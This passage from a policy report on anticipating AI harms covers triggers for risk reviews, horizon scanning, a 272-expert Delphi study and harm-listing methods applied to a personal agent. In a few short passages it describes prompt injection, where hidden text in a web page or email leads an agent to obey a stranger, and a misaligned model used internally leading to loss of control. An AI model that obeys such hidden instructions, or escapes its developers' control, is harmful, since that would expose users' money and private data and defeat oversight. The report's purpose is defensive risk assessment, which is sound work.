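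At the older rate, the horizon grew a little more than threefold in a year. To keep growth between reviews within that limit, a company would now have to hold one about every six months. With a review every three months, the horizon would grow by roughly 80% between reviews.

Task length is only a rough guide to danger, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks may also overstate the models' abilities. Using a stricter standard of 80% success, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that estimates built on METR's measure were 33 times longer than the figure from OpenAI's own data on real work and 41 times longer than the figure from Google's. Models also have weak judgement.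 When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The case against annual review depends mostly on the rate of growth, which looks more reliable than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam's data suggests that abilities on real work are growing more slowly, so the tenfold figure may overstate how much changes in a year in practice. Even so, plans go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest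 horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

Companies can get around scheduled reviews by launching a product the week after one. One remedy is to combine the schedule with another trigger. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came sooner.

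### Release and wider access

A public release is easy to observe and is often the first time a capability can hurt people outside the company. Access can also widen without a new model. If the Department of Veterans Affairs let its counselling app cancel appointments, the app could do a new kind of damage without being retrained. A sensible trigger would therefore cover new groups of users, new tools and the publication of a model's weights, as well as the launch.

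Searching only at release misses any harm that happens earlier. Barnett and Thiergart warn that merely training a powerful, misaligned model and using it inside the company could lead to a loss of control. A search at release is also under pressure from a launch date and a marketing budget. A company can avoid triggering the search by calling a launch a preview, or by splitting a large change into small updates that each look unimportant. Comparing each update with the last version that had a full search would address the splitting.

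### Outside warnings and artificial canaries

Complaints, incident reports, research papers and independent tests can expose problems that nobody inside the company looked for. A serious incident is the clearest of these warnings, but it comes after somebody has been harmed. The EU code's drafters also point out that information about what led to an incident is often scattered, and that companies may lose or overwrite it before they know the incident has happened.

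Outside assessors also depend on what a company lets them publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but readers can't judge whether it is without seeing the evidence.

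An outside warning doesn't have to wait for an accident. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose that experts work out beforehand which advances would signal that a larger change is coming. The name comes from the birds that miners used to detect bad air. The method has three steps:

1. Experts name the milestones that lie between current technology and the change in question.
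2. They draw a map of how the milestones depend on each other, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow progress on B.
3. They pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that everything later must pass through. These are the canaries.

One of their two illustrations is voter manipulation. The organisers would first interview people who run online political campaigns about what holds them back. Suppose the campaigners say that voters leave a conversation once they realise they are talking to a bot. Experts in language technology, linguistics and evolutionary biology would then map the skills a more convincing bot would need. If sentiment analysis (detecting feelings in text) turned out to support many of the other skills, regulators would watch for progress on it.

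For the second illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what stopped machine learning from matching an average adult at economically important tasks. They drew the map themselves and found three candidate canaries, including flexible memory. They acknowledge that such maps are uncertain, that a canary may appear too late to give useful warning of the larger change, and that a good map might speed up the research by showing what to build next. The method also can't begin until someone has named a change to worry about.

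General-purpose models create a further problem for the map, which assumes that abilities arrive in some order. Much of what a convincing bot needs arrived together as language models got better at predicting text. Canaries are probably more useful for changes that require overcoming separate practical obstacles. For instance, before AI agents can commit fraud on a large scale, they need to be able to open accounts and move money as well as write persuasive messages, and investigators can watch each of these abilities separately.

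### When a search is worth its cost

All five triggers will sometimes go off when there is nothing to find. Whether that matters depends on what a search costs and what it can save. A search pays if

p × q × m × L > C + F

Here p is the chance that the advance carries an unknown serious harm, q is the chance that the search finds that harm if it exists, m is the share of the loss that people could then avoid, and L is the size of the loss. On the other side, C is the cost of the search and F is the expected loss from false alarms, such as needless delays.

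Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1%, q is 30%, m is 50% and the possible loss L is $1 billion. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $1.5 million. If the search costs $200,000 and false alarms cost $500,000 on average, the search is well worth doing. If the possible loss is only $100 million, the expected gain drops to $150,000, which is less than the $700,000 total cost. The search breaks even at a possible loss of about $467 million.

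So a company that ran a full search on every advance of the smaller kind would lose money, but it could do better by screening them first. If 10 of 1,000 such advances were dangerous, searching them all would cost $700 million and save $150 million. If a brief screen cost $5,000 per advance and picked out 50 of them, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the screening would cost $5 million and the 50 full searches $35 million. The expected saving would be 8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $120 million. Screening makes the full search worthwhile because it raises p from 1% to 16% for the advances that get one, but two dangerous advances would never get a full search.

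The formula is hard to apply to real decisions, mainly because nobody knows p. It is little help with extreme harms. If L is $1 trillion, a full search is worth its cost whenever p is above roughly 1 in 200,000, and nobody can tell whether a given advance is above or below that. A company that counts only its own costs and losses will tend to search too little, because it pays C while strangers bear most of L. Timing matters because m falls sharply once a developer has published a model's weights.

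### A brief screen for many, a full search for few

The arithmetic supports tiered duties, and the EU code already has a version of them, with lighter tests at set points during a model's life and a full assessment at least before it goes on the market. The triggers could be divided like this:

| Trigger | Enough for a brief screen | Enough for a full search |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A run several times larger than the last one assessed | A first run far beyond anything the developer has trained before |
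| Measured capability | A clear jump on any test relevant to safety | A result that the developer had named in advance as a precursor of serious harm |
| Elapsed time | Three months since the last screen | A year since the last full search, if the system is still in wide use |
| Release or wider access | A new tool or group of users | First public release, or publication of the weights |
| Outside warning | A credible complaint or research finding | A serious incident, or a canary milestone |

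The two tiers should treat doubtful cases differently. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather watch too many canaries than miss one. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, take the same view of rules that restrict AI research, and add that a definition has to keep working when companies relabel their activities to escape it. Erring on the side of inclusion is right for a screen that takes an engineer an afternoon. It is less convincing for a full search, where each false alarm might delay a useful product and repeated false alarms may lead staff to take later searches less seriously.

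A screen also needs a check on the advances it exempts from a search, because the people who fill it in will learn which answers lead to more work. The simplest check is to choose a few exempted advances at random and search them fully anyway. If those searches keep finding serious harms, the screen is too weak.

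## Scanning for signals and pooling expert judgement

When a trigger sets off a search, the developer's staff are likely to think first of harms they have already dealt with. Horizon scanning gathers ideas from a wider group and narrows them to a list short enough to act on. Conservation scientists have run an annual scan for new threats and opportunities since 2009, and *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes how it works. An AI company or a government could follow the same steps.

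### How a horizon scan works

1. The organisers settle the question, the region, how far ahead to look and who will use the answer. Staff at the US Forest Service tried "natural resources and the environment" as a topic, found it too broad and narrowed it to forests.
2. About 25 participants spend several months reading papers, reports and websites. Each sends the facilitator short, anonymous summaries of two to five issues.
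3. The facilitator circulates the summaries and can ask participants which issues they had already heard of, so that the group can drop the familiar ones.
4. Everyone privately scores the issues for a combination of novelty, plausibility and possible impact. The facilitator keeps about twice as many as the final list will hold.
5. Each participant looks for evidence for and against roughly five issues that other people proposed, usually outside their own specialty. The group then meets to discuss them all, without knowing who proposed what.
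6. Participants privately score the issues again.
7. The group publishes the top 15 in a scientific journal.

With 25 participants, such a scan starts with 50 to 125 suggestions, but other scans start with many more. Antarctic researchers invited their whole field to propose questions for the next two decades of research and received about 1,000. At a workshop, 75 representatives reduced these to 80. The best length for the final list depends on who will read it. Wintle and colleagues suggest that a busy policymaker may have time for only 15 to 20 half-page summaries.

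Software can do much of the gathering. The Australian government uses a system called IBIS, which collects news, research and social media posts about animal and plant diseases, and registered users filter them. This can reveal risks without anyone having to think of them beforehand. For example, IBIS once picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought second-hand equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching showed that businesses ruined by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

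Wintle and colleagues warn that automated searches depend on the right keywords and miss anything on a private network. Language models have eased the keyword problem because they can recognise relevant reports that use unexpected words. Private information is still a serious problem for AI, because a company often knows what its new model can do before outsiders do.

### Choices that shape the list

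A scan reflects what its participants know and worry about. Wintle and colleagues want participants who think differently from one another, and consider demographic variety a good proxy for this. For the veterans' counselling chatbot, a panel of machine-learning researchers might list leaked conversations and bad advice, while a veteran, a nurse and a budget officer would be more likely to notice that in-person appointments could disappear. An open call for suggestions also helps, though it mostly reaches people who already follow the subject.

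Novelty is hard to judge. Participants drift towards well-known topics because those are important, and the chair has to be firm to stop them. Asking who has heard of an issue helps, but the answer depends on who is in the room. Security engineers know about prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page hijacks an AI agent that reads it. A hospital manager who is about to buy such an agent may never have heard of it. A scan for the hospital should therefore keep prompt injection, even though a scan for security engineers would drop it. Because the group removes familiar issues, its final list isn't a ranking of the most serious dangers. Someone still has to monitor the familiar issues, a task that Wintle and colleagues call issue-centred scanning.

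Averaging the scores can remove the early signals a scan is meant to catch. Suppose 25 people score two issues out of 10. All of them give the first issue a 6. For the second, 22 people give a 3, while three who work in the relevant laboratories give a 10. The averages are 6 and 3.84, so the scan drops the second issue. Those three may be the only people who understand it, or they may be wrong, and nobody can tell which from the average.

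Wintle and colleagues suggest measuring agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m people each rank n issues. To find S, the organisers add up the ranks each issue received, subtract the average total from each total, and sum the squares of the differences. W is 1 if everyone gives the same order and close to 0 if their orders have little in common. W can reveal a divided panel, but three dissenters out of 25 barely change it, so it is better to look at the spread of scores on each issue as well. The organisers could also let each participant bring back one rejected issue for discussion. Some scans already make an exception for "wild cards", issues whose potential consequences are so severe that they deserve attention even when there is little evidence.

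### The Delphi method

The private scoring and rescoring come from the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. In a standard Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organiser then shows everyone the range of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and each expert may revise their answers, a process that can be repeated several times. The conservation scan differs mainly in bringing people together for a discussion between rounds.

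Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to a famous professor or a boss, and easier to change their minds. Repeating the questions clears up disagreements that come from misunderstanding. For example, two experts might rate the risk of unemployment very differently because one is thinking of layoffs and the other of young people who can't get hired. According to Wintle and colleagues, research has found that the method improves forecasts and group judgements compared with ordinary meetings, though critics have said it confuses opinion with systematic prediction.

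Experts' answers often move closer together from one round to the next, but this does not always mean the group is approaching the truth. One expert may change a rating after learning about an unfamiliar incident from a colleague's account. Another may see a chart of everyone's ratings and move towards the middle because it is uncomfortable to be the odd one out. Anonymity protects experts from pressure by particular individuals, but they can still feel pressure to agree with the majority.

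The written reasons help to distinguish learning from conformity. People who have learned something can usually name the fact or argument that changed their minds, and a minority with better evidence should sometimes move the majority towards its view. Organisers also need to check who leaves, because if dissenters drop out, the remaining answers will converge even if nobody has changed their mind. A better test would be to show some experts only the group's numbers and others only its reasons. If both sets of experts converged equally, conformity would be the likelier explanation for much of the change.

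### The study of 272 AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues applied the Delphi method to AI in three rounds between September and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. The lead researchers work at MIT and the University of Queensland, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study.

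The researchers recruited participants through their own database of authors and conference attendees, nominations by other participants, professional networks and an open self-nomination form. They could track responses only for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of those who gave an employer, about 45% worked at universities and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. Of those who gave a region, about 79% were in North America or Europe.

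The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They cover discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, people's reliance on AI, social and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

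For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage of a less measurable kind, such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

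| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

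"Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or a misaligned system, so it overlaps with the weapons category. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, only five remained above 10%. Three of these are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

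Experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were to each risk, and how responsible each actor was for dealing with it. Responsibility combined an actor's obligation to lead, its ability to help and its part in causing the harm. Experts rated users and other people affected by AI as the most vulnerable actors, usually with a median of 4 or 5. For responsibility, affected people received only 2 or 3 on most risks, while developers of general-purpose AI typically received 4 or 5, as did the group of governments, regulators and standards bodies. The industries rated most vulnerable were information, finance and national security.

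The panel's comments show why some disagreements lasted. One expert compared AI developers with social media companies, and thought it more effective to intervene with companies than with individual users. Another compared AI to a knife, and argued that knife makers blamed for knife crime would end up selling blunt knives. Saeri and colleagues consider such disagreements largely a matter of values, which more data would not settle.

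For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. (Their supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) Of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. They conclude that experts agree most about the extremes, but the pattern is partly arithmetic, because a median of 5 on a five-point scale requires at least half the experts to choose 5.

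### What such ratings can establish

The study is good evidence of what a large group of AI risk specialists worries about and whom they expect to act, but much weaker evidence that the true chance of a catastrophe from, say, AI-assisted weapons is 21% and not 2%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. An average of 20% could mean that everyone gave 20%, or that a fifth of the panel gave 100% and the rest gave 0%. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and the researchers did not test those answers for consensus.

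The probabilities may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each participant rated the risks they specialised in. The researchers note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Part of the gap, though, comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 used a much stricter test, such as 800 million deaths, while in the Delphi study any one of ten kinds of harm could count. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after learning that some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

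The ranking also needs careful interpretation. The top three risks have the same average severity to two decimal places. A race between developers is mostly a cause of other harms on the list, so the probabilities can't simply be added together. When all 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked 20th for severity.

The estimates for pragmatic efforts are harder to interpret because the researchers did not define the efforts, so experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers did not ask which measures would work. A company with a limited budget would also need to know this, since a moderate risk that is easy to fix may deserve money before a severe one that nobody knows how to reduce.

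Another difficulty is how the researchers passed comments back to the panel. Participants could read one another's remarks in full, but they also saw summaries, and an AI system had written at least some of these. A summary that played down a minority argument could have influenced participants who didn't read the full remarks.

The study's fixed list of 24 risks also left little room to discover new ones, so it can help set priorities among known risks but can't replace a horizon scan. Its results date quickly too. At the growth rate METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks that AI models could complete would have nearly quadrupled between the last round and publication.

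### Who scans AI continuously

National AI institutes test advanced models for governments, so they can learn of some new capabilities without waiting for a published paper. These tests are less useful for spotting changes in how people behave, such as a new method of fraud that uses an old model. The institutes also have to compete with AI companies for staff. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the EU code's safety chapter praised Britain's AI Security Institute for hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The British institute made offers quickly, paid technical staff far more than the government normally does, and used its own headhunters, some of whom travelled to California.

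The United Nations has a broader but slower body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers seven areas, from AI science and economics to security and child safety. The panel warns chiefly that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, and it also raises the evidence dilemma. It will report annually and publish briefs on fast-moving issues in between. The annual reports will be too slow to give early warning, but they could be valuable to countries with no institute of their own. The briefs could give earlier warning if the panel can produce them within weeks.

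Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland and Norway are leading a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the proposal and the EU supports it, but the United States opposes international regulation of AI.

Companies can also scan for themselves. The World Economic Forum's *Preparing for the Future* (2026), which has a foreword dated May and came out in June, offers a method for organisations that deal with online harm. It has six parts, which the Forum calls pillars:

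- Frame and govern: decide on the question, its limits and who has the authority to act.
- Sense: scan for signs of change.
- Model: work out how a change could lead to harm.
- Assess readiness: check whether existing defences would cope.
- Install early warning: keep watching for signs that the harm is developing.
- Synthesize: put the findings into a form that a decision maker can use.

The Forum suggests scanning for cheaper tools for abuse, new ways to profit from it, wider access to potential victims and new tricks for avoiding detection. Staff record what is normal for each indicator and agree in advance how large or lasting a change should worry them. They log each change they notice, along with why it might matter, what would have to be true for it to become serious, how good the evidence is and how soon it could matter.

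The Forum's running example is the spread of cheap kits for impersonating people with AI. A company would log news reports of voice-cloning fraud, along with internal signs such as a sudden rise in attempts to recover locked accounts. Neither sign proves much alone, but together they justify a closer look. The company can then tighten protections that already cover the harm, test those that might not work or build new ones where none exist. If the harm is still too unpredictable for any of these, the company can set tripwires and make sure that victims can get help.

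This is a sensible way to organise the work, and the Forum is right to insist that somebody be accountable for acting on the results. But the Forum drew the method from consultations with practitioners, which are better evidence of what organisations do than of what prevents harm.

### The EU's missing foresight unit

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models asked the Commission to give the office a technical foresight unit, as also reported in MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). They thought highly of the office's staff but said there were too few of them and they constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier AI developments and consider what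 they meant for the office's work. They wanted the unit to hire people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI.

The Commission does not appear to have created one. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page, which includes events up to May 2026, lists six units and two advisers, none of them for foresight. Later announcements about the office do not mention such a unit either. Parts of the job have gone to other groups:

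- The office's policy coordination unit monitors "trends and investment", according to EUbusiness, but it also has to promote the use of AI.
- A planned AI Observatory will track trends and the effects of AI in particular sectors.
- A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises on general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) explains.
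- More than 100 experts contributed to a report on frontier AI in July 2026, but the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) describes its subject as Europe's competitiveness, sovereignty and security.

The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* mentions a discussion in November 2026 of recent AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, so someone is evidently following the technology. But an occasional review is different from a team with time set aside to look for things nobody has asked about. The deadlines have probably become more pressing since the office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people, while Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.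 The code's chairs had supported a safety unit of 100. Its remit includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, according to Fortune (2026).

Developers have to send the AI Office confidential information about how they manage risk. A foresight unit inside the office could compare this with what outsiders were noticing, which would give it an advantage over almost every other scanner. The unit would still need a way to influence enforcement, or its reports could arrive too late to matter, as some of the Office of Technology Assessment's did.

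It would also need to look beyond the usual experts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, the chair and vice-chair of the EU's Scientific Panel, both co-authored the Delphi study, and many of its co-authors also served on the study's own panel. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but when several expert bodies agree about a risk, some of the same people's opinions may have been counted twice.

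## Working from a capability to a list of harms

Once a scan has picked out a capability that deserves attention, someone has to work out how it could hurt people, in enough detail for an engineer or a lawyer to act on. For example, "the agent copies a diagnosis from the user's email into a shop's order form" is specific enough for a developer to prevent, while "privacy" is too vague to be much use. There are several different ways to list harms, and each tends to miss some that another would catch. This is easiest to see by applying them all to one product.

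### A personal agent

In 2026 companies sell personal agents to ordinary subscribers. The user connects an email account, a calendar and a payment card, and the agent browses the web, sends messages and buys things for the user, often without asking about each step. The team should first list what the agent can access and what it can do without approval. A description like "helps with everyday tasks" is too vague, because it doesn't show that an agent with access to ten years of email can also find passwords, medical letters and other people's secrets.

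The next step is to ask what now takes less money or effort, and for whom. A personal assistant used to cost a salary, and now someone with little money, or with a disability that makes websites hard to use, can have something like one. But effort also used to limit some kinds of bad behaviour. Few people would phone ten restaurants, book a table at each and cancel nine on the night, but an agent can do this from a one-sentence instruction. A fraudster who once had time to research only a few victims a week can have an agent research hundreds and write to each individually.

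Some direct harms are obvious from these notes, such as wrong purchases, messages sent to the wrong person and stolen money. The methods are mostly useful for finding the less obvious harms.

### Prompting from a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a classified list of known kinds of harm. For each category, the team asks how the product could cause that kind of harm and lists the answers under standard headings. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) suggests using its 24 categories, which the 272 Delphi experts rated, as a checklist in design reviews. It also sorts risks by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether this is done on purpose, and whether it happens before or after release.

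For the personal agent, the security vulnerabilities category should lead the team to consider prompt injection, which could arrive in any email. The overreliance category might lead them to consider a user who stops checking bank statements, and the multi-agent risks category a shop's sales agent that haggles with thousands of customers' agents and learns which ones give in. A team could easily miss that last harm, because only 7% of the 74 frameworks behind the repository include multi-agent risks. The average framework covers just 8 of the 24 categories, so the choice of taxonomy matters a good deal.

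Taxonomies tend to produce generic entries, because a team can write something true under every heading ("data could leak") without learning anything about the product. The headings can also mislead. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government is watching people, and these need different remedies. They have not tested whether independent users would put a new risk in the same category, and the repository contains no estimates of likelihood or severity. A taxonomy also leaves little room for truly new harms, as does the Delphi study's fixed list.

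### Asking who is affected

Another approach starts from people. The team lists everyone the product touches, including those who never chose to use it, and asks what could happen to each. An ethical matrix, which the bioethicist Ben Mepham originally developed for judging new foods, sets this out as a grid with people in the rows and problematic behaviours in the columns. A small one for the agent might look like this:

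| | The agent misreads a request | The agent follows a stranger's hidden instruction | The agent works as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Pays for the wrong flight and can't get a refund | Loses money or private messages | Gradually loses track of spending |
| User's friends and colleagues | Receive a confidential email meant for someone else | Get a fraudulent request from an address they trust | Can't tell whether the user wrote a message |
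| Small shop | Has to process a return | Ships goods to a thief and bears the loss | Gets many orders that customers soon cancel |
| Person without an agent | Probably nothing | May be the target of the next fraud | Finds tickets and appointments already taken |

The last column is the one that engineers are most likely to leave out, because nothing in it is a fault.

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, tried a version of this method on AI for diagnosing disease and for hiring. Their columns were five kinds of bias, such as training data that leaves out part of the population. They used GPT-4 to suggest who would be affected and to help write short scenarios. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students, mostly in technical subjects, each judged two scenarios, choosing up to two harms for each from a fixed list. ChatGPT also answered the questions, and the researchers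 pooled its answers with the students'.

Predictably, when a diagnostic model was too simple to fit its data, 80% of answers included damage to the patient's health. Tantalaki and colleagues also tested whether different biases led people to expect different harms. Only one of eight tests showed a difference at the usual 5% threshold, for harms to groups of patients, such as stereotyping. Five passed the looser 10% threshold chosen for exploration, but there were few answers per scenario, and the researchers describe the borderline results as tentative. Some students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence.

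The fixed list makes answers easy to count, but nobody could report a harm the researchers had not thought of. They also removed harms to society as a whole, because these are hard to trace to a particular design decision. Most of the students were imagining somebody else's position, so a developer who wants to know what shopkeepers worry about will do better to ask shopkeepers.

### Following effects with a futures wheel

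The futures wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn described in the early 1970s, is a method for finding the effects of effects. Participants write a change in the middle of a page and ask what would happen next. They write the answers in a ring around it, ask the same question of each answer, and usually stop after three rings.

For the agent, the centre might be "most people shop through an agent". One effect in the first ring is that fewer people look at shops' web pages. In the second ring, shops spend less on advertising to people and more on influencing agents, perhaps by wording product descriptions so that agents prefer them. In the third ring, the companies that make agents could charge shops for favourable treatment, and users would pay more without knowing why. Testing whether the agent can buy a product would not reveal this harm.

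Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested whether language models could do this work. They applied the wheel to a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative and an imagined app that matches people who want to die with providers. Six simulated participants filled in each wheel separately. All ran on the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, but each had a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. Without these attitudes, more than 90% of the third-ring effects were risks rather than benefits. Each wheel was run 30 times, and a run produced 86 to 110 consequences on average, depending on the product. Further steps sorted these and reduced them to 27 to 47 distinct risks.

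For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in wheels on their own, some with optional help from AI. Without that help, experts produced 7 to 17 risks per product and laypeople 14 to 20. Other experts rated the risks without knowing who or what had produced them. They judged 93% of the simulated participants' risks to be systemic, meaning their effects would spread widely through society. For most groups of people working without AI, the figure was between 12% and 43%, but it was 100% for experts assessing the assisted-dying app. Raters thought the human participants' risks were more likely and more severe than the simulated participants' risks, but less original.

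Seven specialists interviewed by the researchers were stricter, accepting about three-quarters of the simulated risks as systemic. They rejected some as too vague and others because the product could not plausibly cause them. One doubted that griefbots could bring about "a collapse of social cohesion". This is the wheel's usual weakness, because a long enough chain of reasonable-looking links can connect almost any product to social breakdown. It helps to write down what would have to be true at each link, and to stop when nobody can name a mechanism.

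### Methods from safety engineering

Engineers have more disciplined ways of finding what could go wrong inside a system. Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set out in a 1949 procedure, starts with a list of a system's parts or steps. For each one, analysts write down how it could fail, the possible causes and effects of the failure, and how someone would notice it. In many versions, they then score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

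One line for the agent could be that the payment page times out, the agent tries again, and the user pays twice. This might score 3 for severity, 6 for frequency and 4 for detection, which multiply to 72. Sending the user's medical records to a stranger might score 9, 2 and 4, which also multiply to 72. Few people would consider these equally urgent, so the product of the scores shouldn't decide the order by itself.

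The method also examines one failure at a time, and many accidents happen when every part does what its designer intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to deal with this. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as stolen money, and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives instructions to what, and what information comes back.
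3. For each instruction, ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why someone or something might give the unsafe instruction, or why a safe one might not take effect.

The third step uses four standard questions. For the instruction "pay", the agent might fail to pay when it should, so that the user's home insurance lapses. It might pay when it shouldn't, such as on a fake invoice. It might pay at the wrong time or in the wrong order, buying a flight before the user's employer has approved the leave. Or it might keep paying for too long, continuing a subscription that the user no longer wants. In the fourth step, the team might discover that the approval screen shows the seller's name but not the account that will receive the money, so the user could approve a payment to a thief even when the agent, the screen and the user all behave as the design intended.

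STPA takes time and needs a fairly detailed design, so it is hard to use on a capability alone. Its results also depend on what the analysts include in the diagram. If they draw only the user, the agent and the payment system, they won't find harm to people who can no longer get a restaurant table.

A team can first ask the simpler engineering question of whether the system is good enough for the job. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) draws on 774 AI cases, 261 of them cases of harm, to identify what makes systems fall short of the performance a task requires. Moderate accuracy is enough to transcribe a voicemail, since the recipient can guess the odd wrong word, but not to transcribe a court case. Similarly, an agent could be reliable enough to draft emails but not to send them. An agent that gets 99% of purchases right will still get two wrong a year, on average, for a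 user who makes 200. The paper leaves out deliberate misuse such as identity theft, so a team whose product holds payment cards would need another method for that.

### The pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the team that the project has already failed and asks everyone to write down why. People work alone for a few minutes, then read out their reasons in turn. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. It gives people permission to criticise a plan that their boss likes.

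In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event lay in the past or the future and whether it was certain or merely possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they took the event as certain. Moving it into the past made little difference by itself. Klein cited the experiment and wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. But the researchers counted and classified the reasons without checking them against what later happened, so the study is evidence of fuller explanations rather than more accurate ones. It does suggest that the leader should say "this failed" and not "this might fail".

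For the agent, the leader could say that it is December 2027 and the company has withdrawn the product after a public scandal. Someone might answer that a violent man had set up the agent on his partner's phone and used it to read her messages and cancel her appointments. People could also find this harm using a checklist, under surveillance or manipulation, but they probably find it more easily when they have to explain a disaster. The drawback is that the exercise tends to draw attention away from slow changes, such as users forgetting how to handle their own affairs, because these rarely end in a withdrawal. Harms that come from commercial success don't fit the exercise at all unless the leader changes the question.

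### Transfer from recorded incidents

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC collect reports of AI systems that have caused harm or controversy. A team can search them for cases that resemble its own product, though deciding which ones do is the hard part. It can then ask what conditions made each failure possible and check whether those conditions are present again.

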